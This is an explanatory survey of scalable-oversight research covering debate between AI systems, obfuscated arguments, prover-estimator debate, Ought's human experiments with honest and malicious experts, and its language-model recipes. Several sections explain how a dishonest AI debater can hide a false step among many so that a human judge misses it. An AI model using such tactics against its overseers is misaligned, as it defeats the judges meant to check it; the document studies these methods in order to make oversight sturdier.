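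In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for such experts. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. One supports the answer with sub-claims, and the other picks a sub-claim it thinks is false. The first then supports that sub-claim with further sub-claims, and so on until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly. The judge must follow a single path through this tree of claims because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument broken into steps that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

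Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. They had people debate physics problems and changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and other tricks, but they couldn't fix what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are bad, and the argument has so many steps that random checks will probably miss the few bad ones.

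A cryptographic example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but no known method can find them in a practical time. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

Formal logic gives a dishonest debater a general way to defend a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then argues for two sub-claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which if nobody knows whether A is true. The debater can split both again with new statements in a way that still leaves one false step. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false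 one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could probably explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics arguments. They saw no easy way to find the mistake in dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, other than checking every step. Honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent could also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

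They thought the problem might limit amplification too. Workers in a tree can split a question they could have answered directly into sub-questions that none of them can answer. Voting on those sub-questions won't help if everyone is guessing.

They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of something without being able to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. This is a version of Ought's worry about evidence that people can't put into words.

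### Letting the opponent be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a game between a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob, in which the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim in question.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
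3. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that sub-claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction. In the last round, human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is measured by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new probabilities for its parts.

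Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob only has to report his uncertainty honestly, by giving each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little.

The drawback is that an honest Alice may lose. If her claim needs a hundred sub-claims to be true, Bob can shave a little off the probability of each until the whole claim looks unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's split to be stable. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then for some fixed number ρ,

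P(main answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ means the argument is robust. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the result would require overturning a quarter of the supportive studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, so ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. With a 1% error rate per step, the chain is certain to fail in the worst case, where exactly one step goes wrong every time. If errors are independent, the chance of failure is 63%, which is the complement of the 37% above.

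The proof also requires that Alice can answer every sub-question in her split. Its guarantee holds on average over questions, so mistakes on individual questions remain possible. Bob's work grows by a factor of at least 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

Alice needs a stable split to win with a true claim, but Bob can win on average against false claims even when her split is unstable. The method therefore errs by rejecting some true answers, which is safer than accepting false ones. It works poorly for mathematical proofs, including the short one about groups of prime size, because they usually need every step to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters produce computer-checkable proofs in those cases and keeping debate for looser, empirical claims.

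The paper's first version defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists by giving a procedure for building him, but the procedure needs the true answers, which would take exponential time to obtain. In practice, training would have to find him some other way.

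Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the idea on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She argued that one could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. She and Christiano had asked for a way to accept the honest ones, and she didn't think the protocol provided this for their original examples. But she also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

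### A simpler game and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a follow-up paper by Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026), describes a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. Bob can either show that the split is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or pick a sub-claim at random to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some method, when most don't. She must have mislabelled at least a quarter of the papers she called supportive, so checking one of those at random will reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 out of 99, one wrong label could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects instead that the argument is too fragile.

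With *d* levels of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ*ᵈ* chance of following a lie to the last level, or 1 in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and five levels. The players therefore need to repeat the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching a lie, but this is still far fewer than the about 9.5 billion claims at the end of a full tree with 99 sub-claims at each split. The guarantee now covers each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each player, whatever the other does.

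Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. This makes precise what Barnes and Christiano had concluded informally. When every sub-claim has to hold, ρ is as large as the number of sub-claims, and finding a single hidden flaw takes about as many questions as searching the whole tree, which better debate rules alone won't change.

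It is also unclear whether real models would learn to play such games well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, one as prover and one as estimator, on reading-comprehension questions. Larger models stood in for the human judge. In up to 100 rounds of training, the pair never settled into truthful debate. Either the prover exploited weaknesses in the estimator, or the debates stopped being informative. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the usual training methods can learn. They argued that the models' small size wasn't the whole explanation, but that is hard to establish without trying a bigger model. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts, not on its score in the game, and even before training it sometimes failed to produce a valid probability.

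## Experiments with people doing every task

Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought ran a series of experiments to find out how people cope with a small piece of somebody else's problem, which theory does little to predict. The experiments used no machine learning.

### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Ben Goldhaber ran the Relay experiment for Ought from September to November 2018. Programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had the problem, a shared Google document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes that player left, and a programmer who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed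 the right answer, which the website can check.

Relay was a less restrictive test than a tree of workspaces. Every player could read the original problem, and nobody had to divide it into sub-questions. Only the time limit kept players from understanding the whole problem. Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work if it didn't impose a method.

In all, 103 programmers took part. They spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

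These poor results came partly from a lack of time, since 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. Ought thought one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone, and it expected a relay to be much slower, so many chains stopped before they'd had a fair chance. Some of the failures were also near misses. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001.

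The longest chain, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took nearly seven hours. The players had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits a number had already used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. That line was still there when the last player left, and Ought thought it had probably contributed to the failure. Someone working alone could have spent hours looking for the mistake, but each player had only ten minutes, part of which went to reading the problem, the notes and other people's code.

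One participant later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense on its own. One problem, for example, needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it's for. Ought hoped people would create sub-tasks like this.

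Wentworth, the critic of bureaucracies, passed on a bleaker account from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, supposedly the same person most times, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn. Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that on a 45-minute problem the fifth player might work out the answer from the question alone, without using anything from the first four. For a much harder problem, he guessed that a relay would take over 50 times as long as one person, or more than 250 hours of work split among 1,500 people.

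If Wentworth's informant was right, splitting the problem contributed little to some of the four successes. But the informant's account can't explain every success, because on a problem called Prize Strings, three players quickly built on one another's work and got the answer.

The players got better at handing over their work. They put labels in square brackets so that later players could tell which notes to skip, crossed out dead ends, and wrote tests for parts of the program. Some spent their turn tidying the document instead of working on the problem. Ought found that new players usually tried to get as far as possible in ten minutes, when it would often have been better for the group if they had left things in good order for the next person. Players tended to need several attempts to learn this, and most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems.

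Ought rightly drew no firm comparison with solo work. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone in any amount of time, so their failures may have had nothing to do with splitting. No matched group of programmers worked alone on the same puzzles, and nobody knows how long a relay would have needed for the 36 unsolved problems. Ought concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient on problems of this kind. By the end of 2018 it had begun running relays with regular teams, which would have been a fairer test, but it then dropped the project. Goldhaber later said he had learned a lot about designing software for such work, but not much about whether hard problems can be split.

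### Ninety seconds on a reading question

That same autumn, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit) and similar places. In six of the sessions, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Here the participants did have narrow contexts, since each saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

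Ought estimated that a tree took 6 to 24 times as long as one person working alone, and possibly longer. Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

The rules caused part of the trouble. The 90-second limit made everyone frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. The participants also never agreed on some basic habits, such as whether to use leftover time in their budgets or hand it back.

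Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions but said that, if pressed, he would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He felt confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably. He also suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hard part, and the choice of task supports him, since anyone who can take part in such a session can already read the passage and answer the question. Success would have shown that people can coordinate through short written messages, but not that a tree of workers can understand something none of them could understand alone.

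### A judge who can't read the review

After Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019, it created that gap artificially. A judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters. Two experts could read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither expert could lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

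The judge could not directly check whether the reply to a question was true, so each question started a new trial. The honest and malicious experts both answered the question, and a different judge, who could also ask questions, had to choose between their answers. This continued until a judge felt able to choose without asking anything.

In an invented example, a review of a band's new album praises their first album for several paragraphs and then calls the new one tired. The malicious expert answers that the reviewer loves the new album and quotes "a thrilling debut". The first judge asks whether that phrase refers to the album under review. A second judge, who sees only this smaller question and the two experts' answers to it, may need only the sentence containing the quotation. The honest expert can supply that sentence, and the first judge then learns that the praise was for the first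 album.

Ought didn't report how often judges chose the honest answer, and the rest of its October 2019 report is mainly about why this was hard to measure. The trees grew too quickly because a judge who asks all six questions starts six trials, and if the judges in those trials do the same, there are 36 more, then 216. In the worst case Ought described, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions for over two months, and the first judge still hadn't chosen an answer.

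Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on a single path down the tree to examine and conceded the rest to each other. This takes much less work and is close to the debate procedure of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, but it works only if the honest expert knows which branch contains the lie. An expert with a one-page review in front of them usually does, which makes this setting much easier than the physics arguments in which Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters couldn't locate the flaw.

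Ought had also hoped that people playing to win would find good ways to question the experts. Participants invented tactics, but many relied on the particular rules or on the habits of music reviewers. Ought's staff found it hard to think of better ones. Ought decided that a few people with a background in probability and logic needed to work on strategies full time.

Ought collected several proposals for solving this problem but didn't consider any of them sufficient by itself. Liam Donovan suggested asking both experts how likely each answer was to be the better one, and which parts were likely to mislead. Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then following it. This is like the question about approaches in the bathtub example, except that one of the experts is now trying to cheat. Saunders also proposed that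 the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, so that judges would only have to check it.

These experiments showed that people can play the game, and they revealed practical problems that nobody could have predicted from the diagram. They provide little evidence about how well skilled judges would do, because the rules kept changing, players finished few trees, and they were still learning what to ask. Ought said in 2019 that its experiments had been changing a lot from week to week, and that stopping at any point to scale one up would have been a mistake.

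### One step of an argument at a time

Ought's last experiment with people largely followed Saunders's proposal. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The same expert then built a claim tree, an argument laid out as a main claim, supporting subclaims, and quotations. If the claim was false, the tree still had to make it look well supported. A second expert added quotations from the review that undermined each step.

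Each judge saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. In debate, a judge usually sees the entire exchange.

One of Ought's trees was an argument that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a Chinese ban. It had four subclaims, so there were five steps to judge. At least four people rated each step, and Ought had to combine their ratings into one verdict on the tree. The subclaims below are shortened from Ought's, and the ratings are invented to show how the calculation works.

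| Step | Four ratings (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer emphasises the film's political view of Chinese history | 70, 78, 90, 94 | 70 | 76 | 84 |
| Reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism | 60, 72, 84, 90 | 60 | 69 | 78 |
| Reviewer describes a politically charged reception | 76, 80, 84, 96 | 76 | 79 | 82 |
| Reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban | 66, 78, 90, 96 | 66 | 75 | 84 |
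| The four subclaims establish the main claim | 20, 64, 80, 90 | 21 | 53 | 72 |

A lower percentile gives more weight to the doubters. With four ratings, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest, so the combined rating in the last row is 20 + 0.75 × (64 − 20) = 53. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating. A step counts as valid if its combined rating exceeds the threshold.

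Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, which counts the tree as true only if every step passes. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, all five steps pass and the method accepts the claim. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, the method rejects the claim because of the single rating of 20. It also rejects the claim with the median and a threshold of 75%, because the last step's median is 72.

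The claim was false. The reviewer was pleased by the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, not of its political statement. The subclaims contain many references to politics and to excitement, but none connects the two.

### How well the judges did

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 for which every step had at least four ratings. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges made 2,722 judgments, including some on the same claims with no argument attached (depth 0) and with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees (depth 2) averaged about four steps.

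When the judges saw no arguments, they were guessing. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. So they couldn't have got the answers from general knowledge about films.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because accepting a false claim is the dangerous error. Recall is the share of true claims accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. For the first row below, Ought looked at the data and then chose the percentile and threshold that gave the best recall at depth 2 while keeping precision above 80%. The other rows are settings it published for comparison, and their counts are calculated from the rates it reported.

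| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and the last row is barely better than that. The top row is more impressive, since someone who accepted 11 of the 49 trees at random would have only about a 0.2% chance of including ten or more true ones. But that calculation assumes a setting fixed in advance. Ought searched the whole range of percentiles and thresholds, and few of the combinations did this well.

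Other evidence doesn't depend on finding the best setting. At the 25th percentile, nine of the false trees contained a step that judges rated below 25%, compared with one of the true trees. The judges noticed some bad steps without seeing the rest of the argument, as factored evaluation requires.

However, different people gave the same step very different ratings, and most steps averaged above 50% even when the claim was false. Everyone found some of the true claims obviously true, but they never all agreed that a false claim was obviously false. This is why the best settings rely on the lowest rating, from the most suspicious person. That rule is awkward to build on because the lowest rating tends to fall as more people judge a step, and Ought hadn't fixed the number of judges.

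Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, and eventually wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But under the weakest-link rule, more steps mean more chances for someone to doubt a sound step. In the top row, 42% of true claims survived about four steps. With five times as many steps and equally unreliable judging, about 1% would survive (0.42⁵). Deeper trees can work only if their steps are so much simpler that people stop disagreeing about them.

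The experiment couldn't test this. With a separately chosen setting for each depth, accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the depths really differed. The two depths also don't seem to cover the same number of trees. Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but its counts of right and wrong verdicts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. Removing the two extra trees would leave depth 1 with between 31 and 33 correct verdicts, against 34 at depth 2. Adding subclaims therefore produced at most three more correct verdicts, and the judges who rated the main claim at depth 2 also had somewhat more text to work from.

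### Why the judges got it wrong

Ought studied the mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It discussed nine false claims that the method had accepted, although its published rates for this setting imply eight.

In eight of the nine trees, judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence, as in the tree about the Chinese ban. The format made this mistake hard to prevent, because the expert arguing against a tree could reply only with quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were too complicated, where a judge had to weigh the exact wording of a claim against several pieces of evidence.

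Other trees went wrong because a quotation meant something different in context. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and a reader of the full review would know this from scattered details, such as one of them having a college degree. In Ought's notation, *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text:

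P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The rebuttal had room for about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the details that countered the quotation were spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. This problem results directly from narrow context, unlike mistakes made by a careless judge. Ought suggested letting the second expert write a rebuttal as a claim with its own supporting quotations. That would probably help in the activists example, since "one of them has finished college" is short and easy to check, but it would also make every tree bigger.

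The method also rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially, such as choosing a vague claim or an unnecessarily specific subclaim. Better quality control might fix those. Six of the 12 involved indirect evidence, which is harder to deal with. For example, one review described a film by recounting a decent woman's run of small humiliations. The whole paragraph makes clear that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does, so there was nothing short to quote.

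The design limits how far these results generalise. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded ratings from people who said it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly along the way. Ought listed these limitations itself and suggested deciding on the analysis in advance next time, and perhaps starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

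### No further rounds

Ought did not follow these experiments with more of the same kind. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results on LessWrong, and Wei Dai asked in a comment whether this was the final report. He said that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that Ought had talked about doing more, and he asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods like this one. His is the only comment on the post, and Ought didn't reply.

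The staff's 2022 remark about brittle findings is still the closest thing to an answer, and the film-review experiment fits it well. When a judge accepts the claim about the activists, the cause could be the 200-character limit, the ban on written rebuttals, the reviewer's figurative language or factored cognition itself, and the data don't show which. Shah also recalled, though he wasn't sure, that Ought deliberately looked for the hardest cases. If he was right, its failures are weaker evidence about how well splitting would work on ordinary tasks.

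In October 2020, Ought still counted factored cognition and factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches" that machines would probably need to exceed human performance at long-term forecasting. When someone asked in 2022 whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, Ought's staff weren't sure that anyone outside Elicit was. They named a few people who wanted to, including Sam Bowman at New York University and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind, who was interested in the machine-learning side.

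## Case studies of language-model programs at Ought

By 2022, language models could do the job that Ought had given to volunteers in its early experiments, which was to answer a short question with little context and retain nothing afterwards. Ought now wrote its trees of tasks as language-model programs, which it called recipes. A recipe is code that combines many calls to a language model, each with its own prompt.

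In October 2022, Ought (2022) released a tutorial on writing recipes and the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), free software that runs recipes and shows what happened at each step. Recipes depend on models doing individual small tasks well. Ought's public code also includes baseline programs for RAFT, a 2021 benchmark of small real-world tasks.

### A recipe that asks its own sub-questions

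Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, demonstrate recursive question-answering with the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" Creatine is a dietary supplement popular with athletes. The recipe takes a few dozen lines of Python:

1. One call asks the model for two to five sub-questions that make sense on their own.
2. A separate call answers each sub-question, without the original question in its prompt.
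3. A last call gets the original question, with the sub-questions and their answers as background, and writes the final answer.

A setting called depth controls how many layers of sub-questions the model answers. At depth 0 it answers the question directly, at depth 1 it first answers one layer of sub-questions, and at depth 2 each sub-question gets sub-questions of its own. If each split produces five sub-questions, the three depths take 1, 7 and 37 model calls.

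At depth 0, the answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. At depth 1, the answer was that the evidence is mixed, since some studies found better memory and reaction times while others found no significant effect. At depth 2, the answer was that the evidence is inconclusive and more research is needed.

The longer runs gave more cautious answers, but it's hard to attribute this to the splitting. Two of the model's five sub-questions asked for definitions of creatine and cognition. Another, "How does creatine affect cognition?", restated the original question, and the depth-1 answer closely follows the reply to it. So the improvement may have come mostly from asking the same thing twice. The recipe didn't look up any studies. All the answers came from what the model had learned in training, and they conflicted on whether creatine helps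 healthy adults. This was one demonstration on one question, and nobody checked which of the three answers was right.

The exercises in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, the tutorial's page on this recipe, suggest showing the model the question that each sub-question is meant to help answer. They also suggest asking sub-questions one at a time, so that later ones can build on earlier answers. Either change would give the model more context than Ought had allowed people. In the bathtub example, Chloe would have known that the tub was for coins.

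A recipe can also run with a person in place of the model, or with a person correcting the model's drafts. Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer*, the documentation for ICE, defines a recipe as a procedure whose overall answer would be good if a human did each step well in isolation. As in Ought's 2018 design, workers are supposed to remember nothing from earlier steps, but according to the tutorial, this was true of every agent in ICE "except for humans".

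Other recipes in the tutorial give the model tools. One example question is what $500 would grow to in 16 years at 3.7% interest. Without tools, the model's answer was $1,034,957.29. When the model wrote the calculation and Python evaluated it, the result was $894.19, which is correct.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues also had the model check answers. In one problem, someone bakes eight dozen cookies for 16 people, so each person gets six. The model gave the answer "6" a 7% chance of being correct on its own, and 32% when the working was included. They then asked it how likely each of the four steps in the working was to be correct, assuming the earlier ones were, and it gave 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%. All four steps are correct, but multiplying these numbers gives the whole argument only an 18% chance of being correct. The tutorial leaves as an exercise the question of how anyone could ever be confident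 in a long argument on this basis. Ought's film-review judges had also doubted sound steps.

### Traces and a loop for fixing programs

When a recipe that makes hundreds of calls gives a wrong answer, someone has to find the call that went wrong. ICE records every function call in a run, with its inputs and outputs, in a trace. A developer can view the trace as a tree, much like a tree of workspaces, or as a table that puts all calls of one kind side by side. Clicking on a call shows the code behind it and its exact prompt, with the inserted pieces of text in different colours.

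Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought used these traces to improve programs for Elicit. They worried that models trained only on results would outperform systems with visible steps unless developers had better tools for building the latter. Their method is a loop:

1. Write the simplest program that splits the task into steps a model can do.
2. Run it on examples with known correct answers.
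3. Score the results.
4. Use the trace to find the step that caused each failure.
5. Improve that step, by splitting it further or by other means such as a better prompt, and go back to step 2.

Ought produced its own answer keys for two of its three case studies. Two workers on a data-labelling platform each wrote an answer, and someone at Ought reviewed both, usually making substantial changes. Ought also corrected mistakes in the keys that it noticed while scoring its programs. These corrections were sensible, but they may have raised the programs' scores slightly, because a developer is more likely to question the key when a good-looking reply is scored as wrong.

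### Did the trial use a placebo?

Readers of a clinical trial often want to know whether the control group received a placebo, which resembles the treatment but lacks its active ingredient. If it did, the participants probably didn't know which group they were in, which makes the result more trustworthy. Ought's program had to classify each trial by whether it used a placebo and, if it did, describe the placebo. Ought chose the task partly because it was fairly easy and a good place to look for unexpected failures.

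The starting point was the method Elicit used at the time. A ranking model called monoT5 picked the paragraph it ranked most relevant to the question. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family, then answered from that paragraph alone, or replied that the paragraph didn't mention the answer. That model could handle only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), including its answer, or about 14,000 characters, too few for most full papers.

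Elicit's method classified 34 of 48 trials correctly, or 71%. The other 14 trials all had a placebo that it missed. For ten of these, the selected paragraph contained no sign of a placebo, and for four it mentioned one without fully describing it. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, monoT5 picked a passage that compared outcomes in the vitamin C and placebo groups, but the sentence explaining that the placebo was dextrose in water was elsewhere in the paper.

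The 71% score also makes the method look better than it was. The description test covered 20 trials with placebos, and the method had recognised only six of them. If the other 28 of the 48 trials had no placebo, a program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%.

Ought's new program tried to answer the classification question in two ways. One relied on the trial's arms, the groups that received different treatments. The program found the paragraphs that best described the arms, listed the arms and described each one. Then it asked the model whether any arm looked like a placebo and, if so, whether participants could tell which arm they were in.

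The other approach was to go through the paper one paragraph at a time and ask the model whether, according to that paragraph, there was a placebo. A fixed rule then combined the replies. The result was "yes" if at least one paragraph indicated a placebo and none indicated that there wasn't one, and "no" otherwise. The program's final answer was "yes" if either approach had found a placebo and the other didn't contradict it.

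This raised classification accuracy to 98%, or 47 of 48 trials. Reppert and colleagues found from the traces that almost all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph. The questions about trial arms contributed practically nothing, because whenever the model tentatively classified an arm as a placebo, it also classified it as one that participants might be able to identify, so the program recorded the result as "unclear".

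Their worked example contains this mistake. For a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the model correctly described the placebo as the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle, but then answered that participants could tell which one they were getting. The model had already given a clear "yes" when it was shown only the paragraph about the bottles.

Ought had modelled the program on how its staff reason about a paper, but the part with the most reasoning didn't help. The part that helped was closer to exhaustive reading, which a person in a hurry would skip. Nobody could have learned this from the score of 98%, so the study is good evidence that traces are useful, but weaker evidence for imitating human reasoning.

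To describe the placebos, the program compared paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, then used several of them to answer, because the details are often scattered through a paper. It described 13 of the 20 placebos correctly, up from five.

| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's method, one selected paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
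| Ought's final program | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The last row shows the results of a rule Ought wrote that uses no language model. If a paper contains words like "open-label", meaning that participants knew what they were getting, the rule returns "no placebo". Otherwise, it searches for words like "placebo". If it finds one, it returns "yes" and gives the first sentence containing that word as the description. The rule classified only two fewer trials correctly than a program that questioned a model about every paragraph.

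The keyword rule did badly at describing placebos, because the first sentence that mentions a placebo rarely explains what it was. The description task is therefore better evidence that the program could do something simple text-matching couldn't. But the test covered only 20 trials. The final program gave 13 correct descriptions, compared with six from pasting in as much of the paper as possible. That difference had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

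### Whether participants kept to the treatment

In its next case study, Ought tried to determine how well the participants in each arm of a trial had adhered to the treatment. Papers describe adherence in many different words, so a keyword rule wouldn't work. Elicit's method was right for 53% of the 135 arms in the test set, and Ought's best program was right for 70%.

Elicit's method mostly failed by replying that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. This accounted for 51 of its 64 errors, and in all 51 the selected paragraph really didn't contain the answer. Ought therefore worked on selection first, and found an ingenious way to use text-davinci-002 for it. The program shows the model a paragraph and the question, then measures how likely the model finds the stock reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the *t* tokens of that reply have probabilities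 *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

A low score suggests that the paragraph contains an answer. Suppose the reply had only three tokens. After an irrelevant paragraph, their probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.87. After a paragraph about patients who stopped taking their pills, the first probability might fall to 0.1, which would lower the score to 0.42.

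The program kept every paragraph that scored below a threshold, whereas Elicit's method had kept only one. The share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%, and the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61%.

The rest of the gain, from 61% to 70%, came from adding worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a paragraph and an expert's answer. They showed the model how much detail to include. For one question, the model had answered only that both groups in each nursing home had complied well, but with the examples its answer included the patients' average daily intake of about 400 kilocalories from the supplement.

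Two other ideas that sounded reasonable each reduced accuracy from 61% to 54%: using a second pass to remove unneeded paragraphs, and adding background from earlier in the paper to each paragraph.

The headline figures are misleading because only 56 of the 135 arms had any information about adherence in the text of the paper. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than Elicit's method. But the improvement was larger than 17 points on the 56 arms with information to find, which matter most. Elicit's method missed the information for 51 of them, so it gave at most five correct answers there. The final program gave at least 28, going by Ought's count of its errors. It also reported adherence figures more often for arms where the paper had none (12 times, up from six).

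Reppert and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.006 for the gain in adherence, but noted that the calculation treats the 135 answers as independent. Several arms can belong to the same trial, so the p-value somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

### The same program on another field

Ought then tested the program on QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about papers on natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Readers of the papers wrote the questions, and other experts answered them. Ought sampled 100 questions that didn't require a table or figure and judged whether each of the program's answers meant the same as the expert's.

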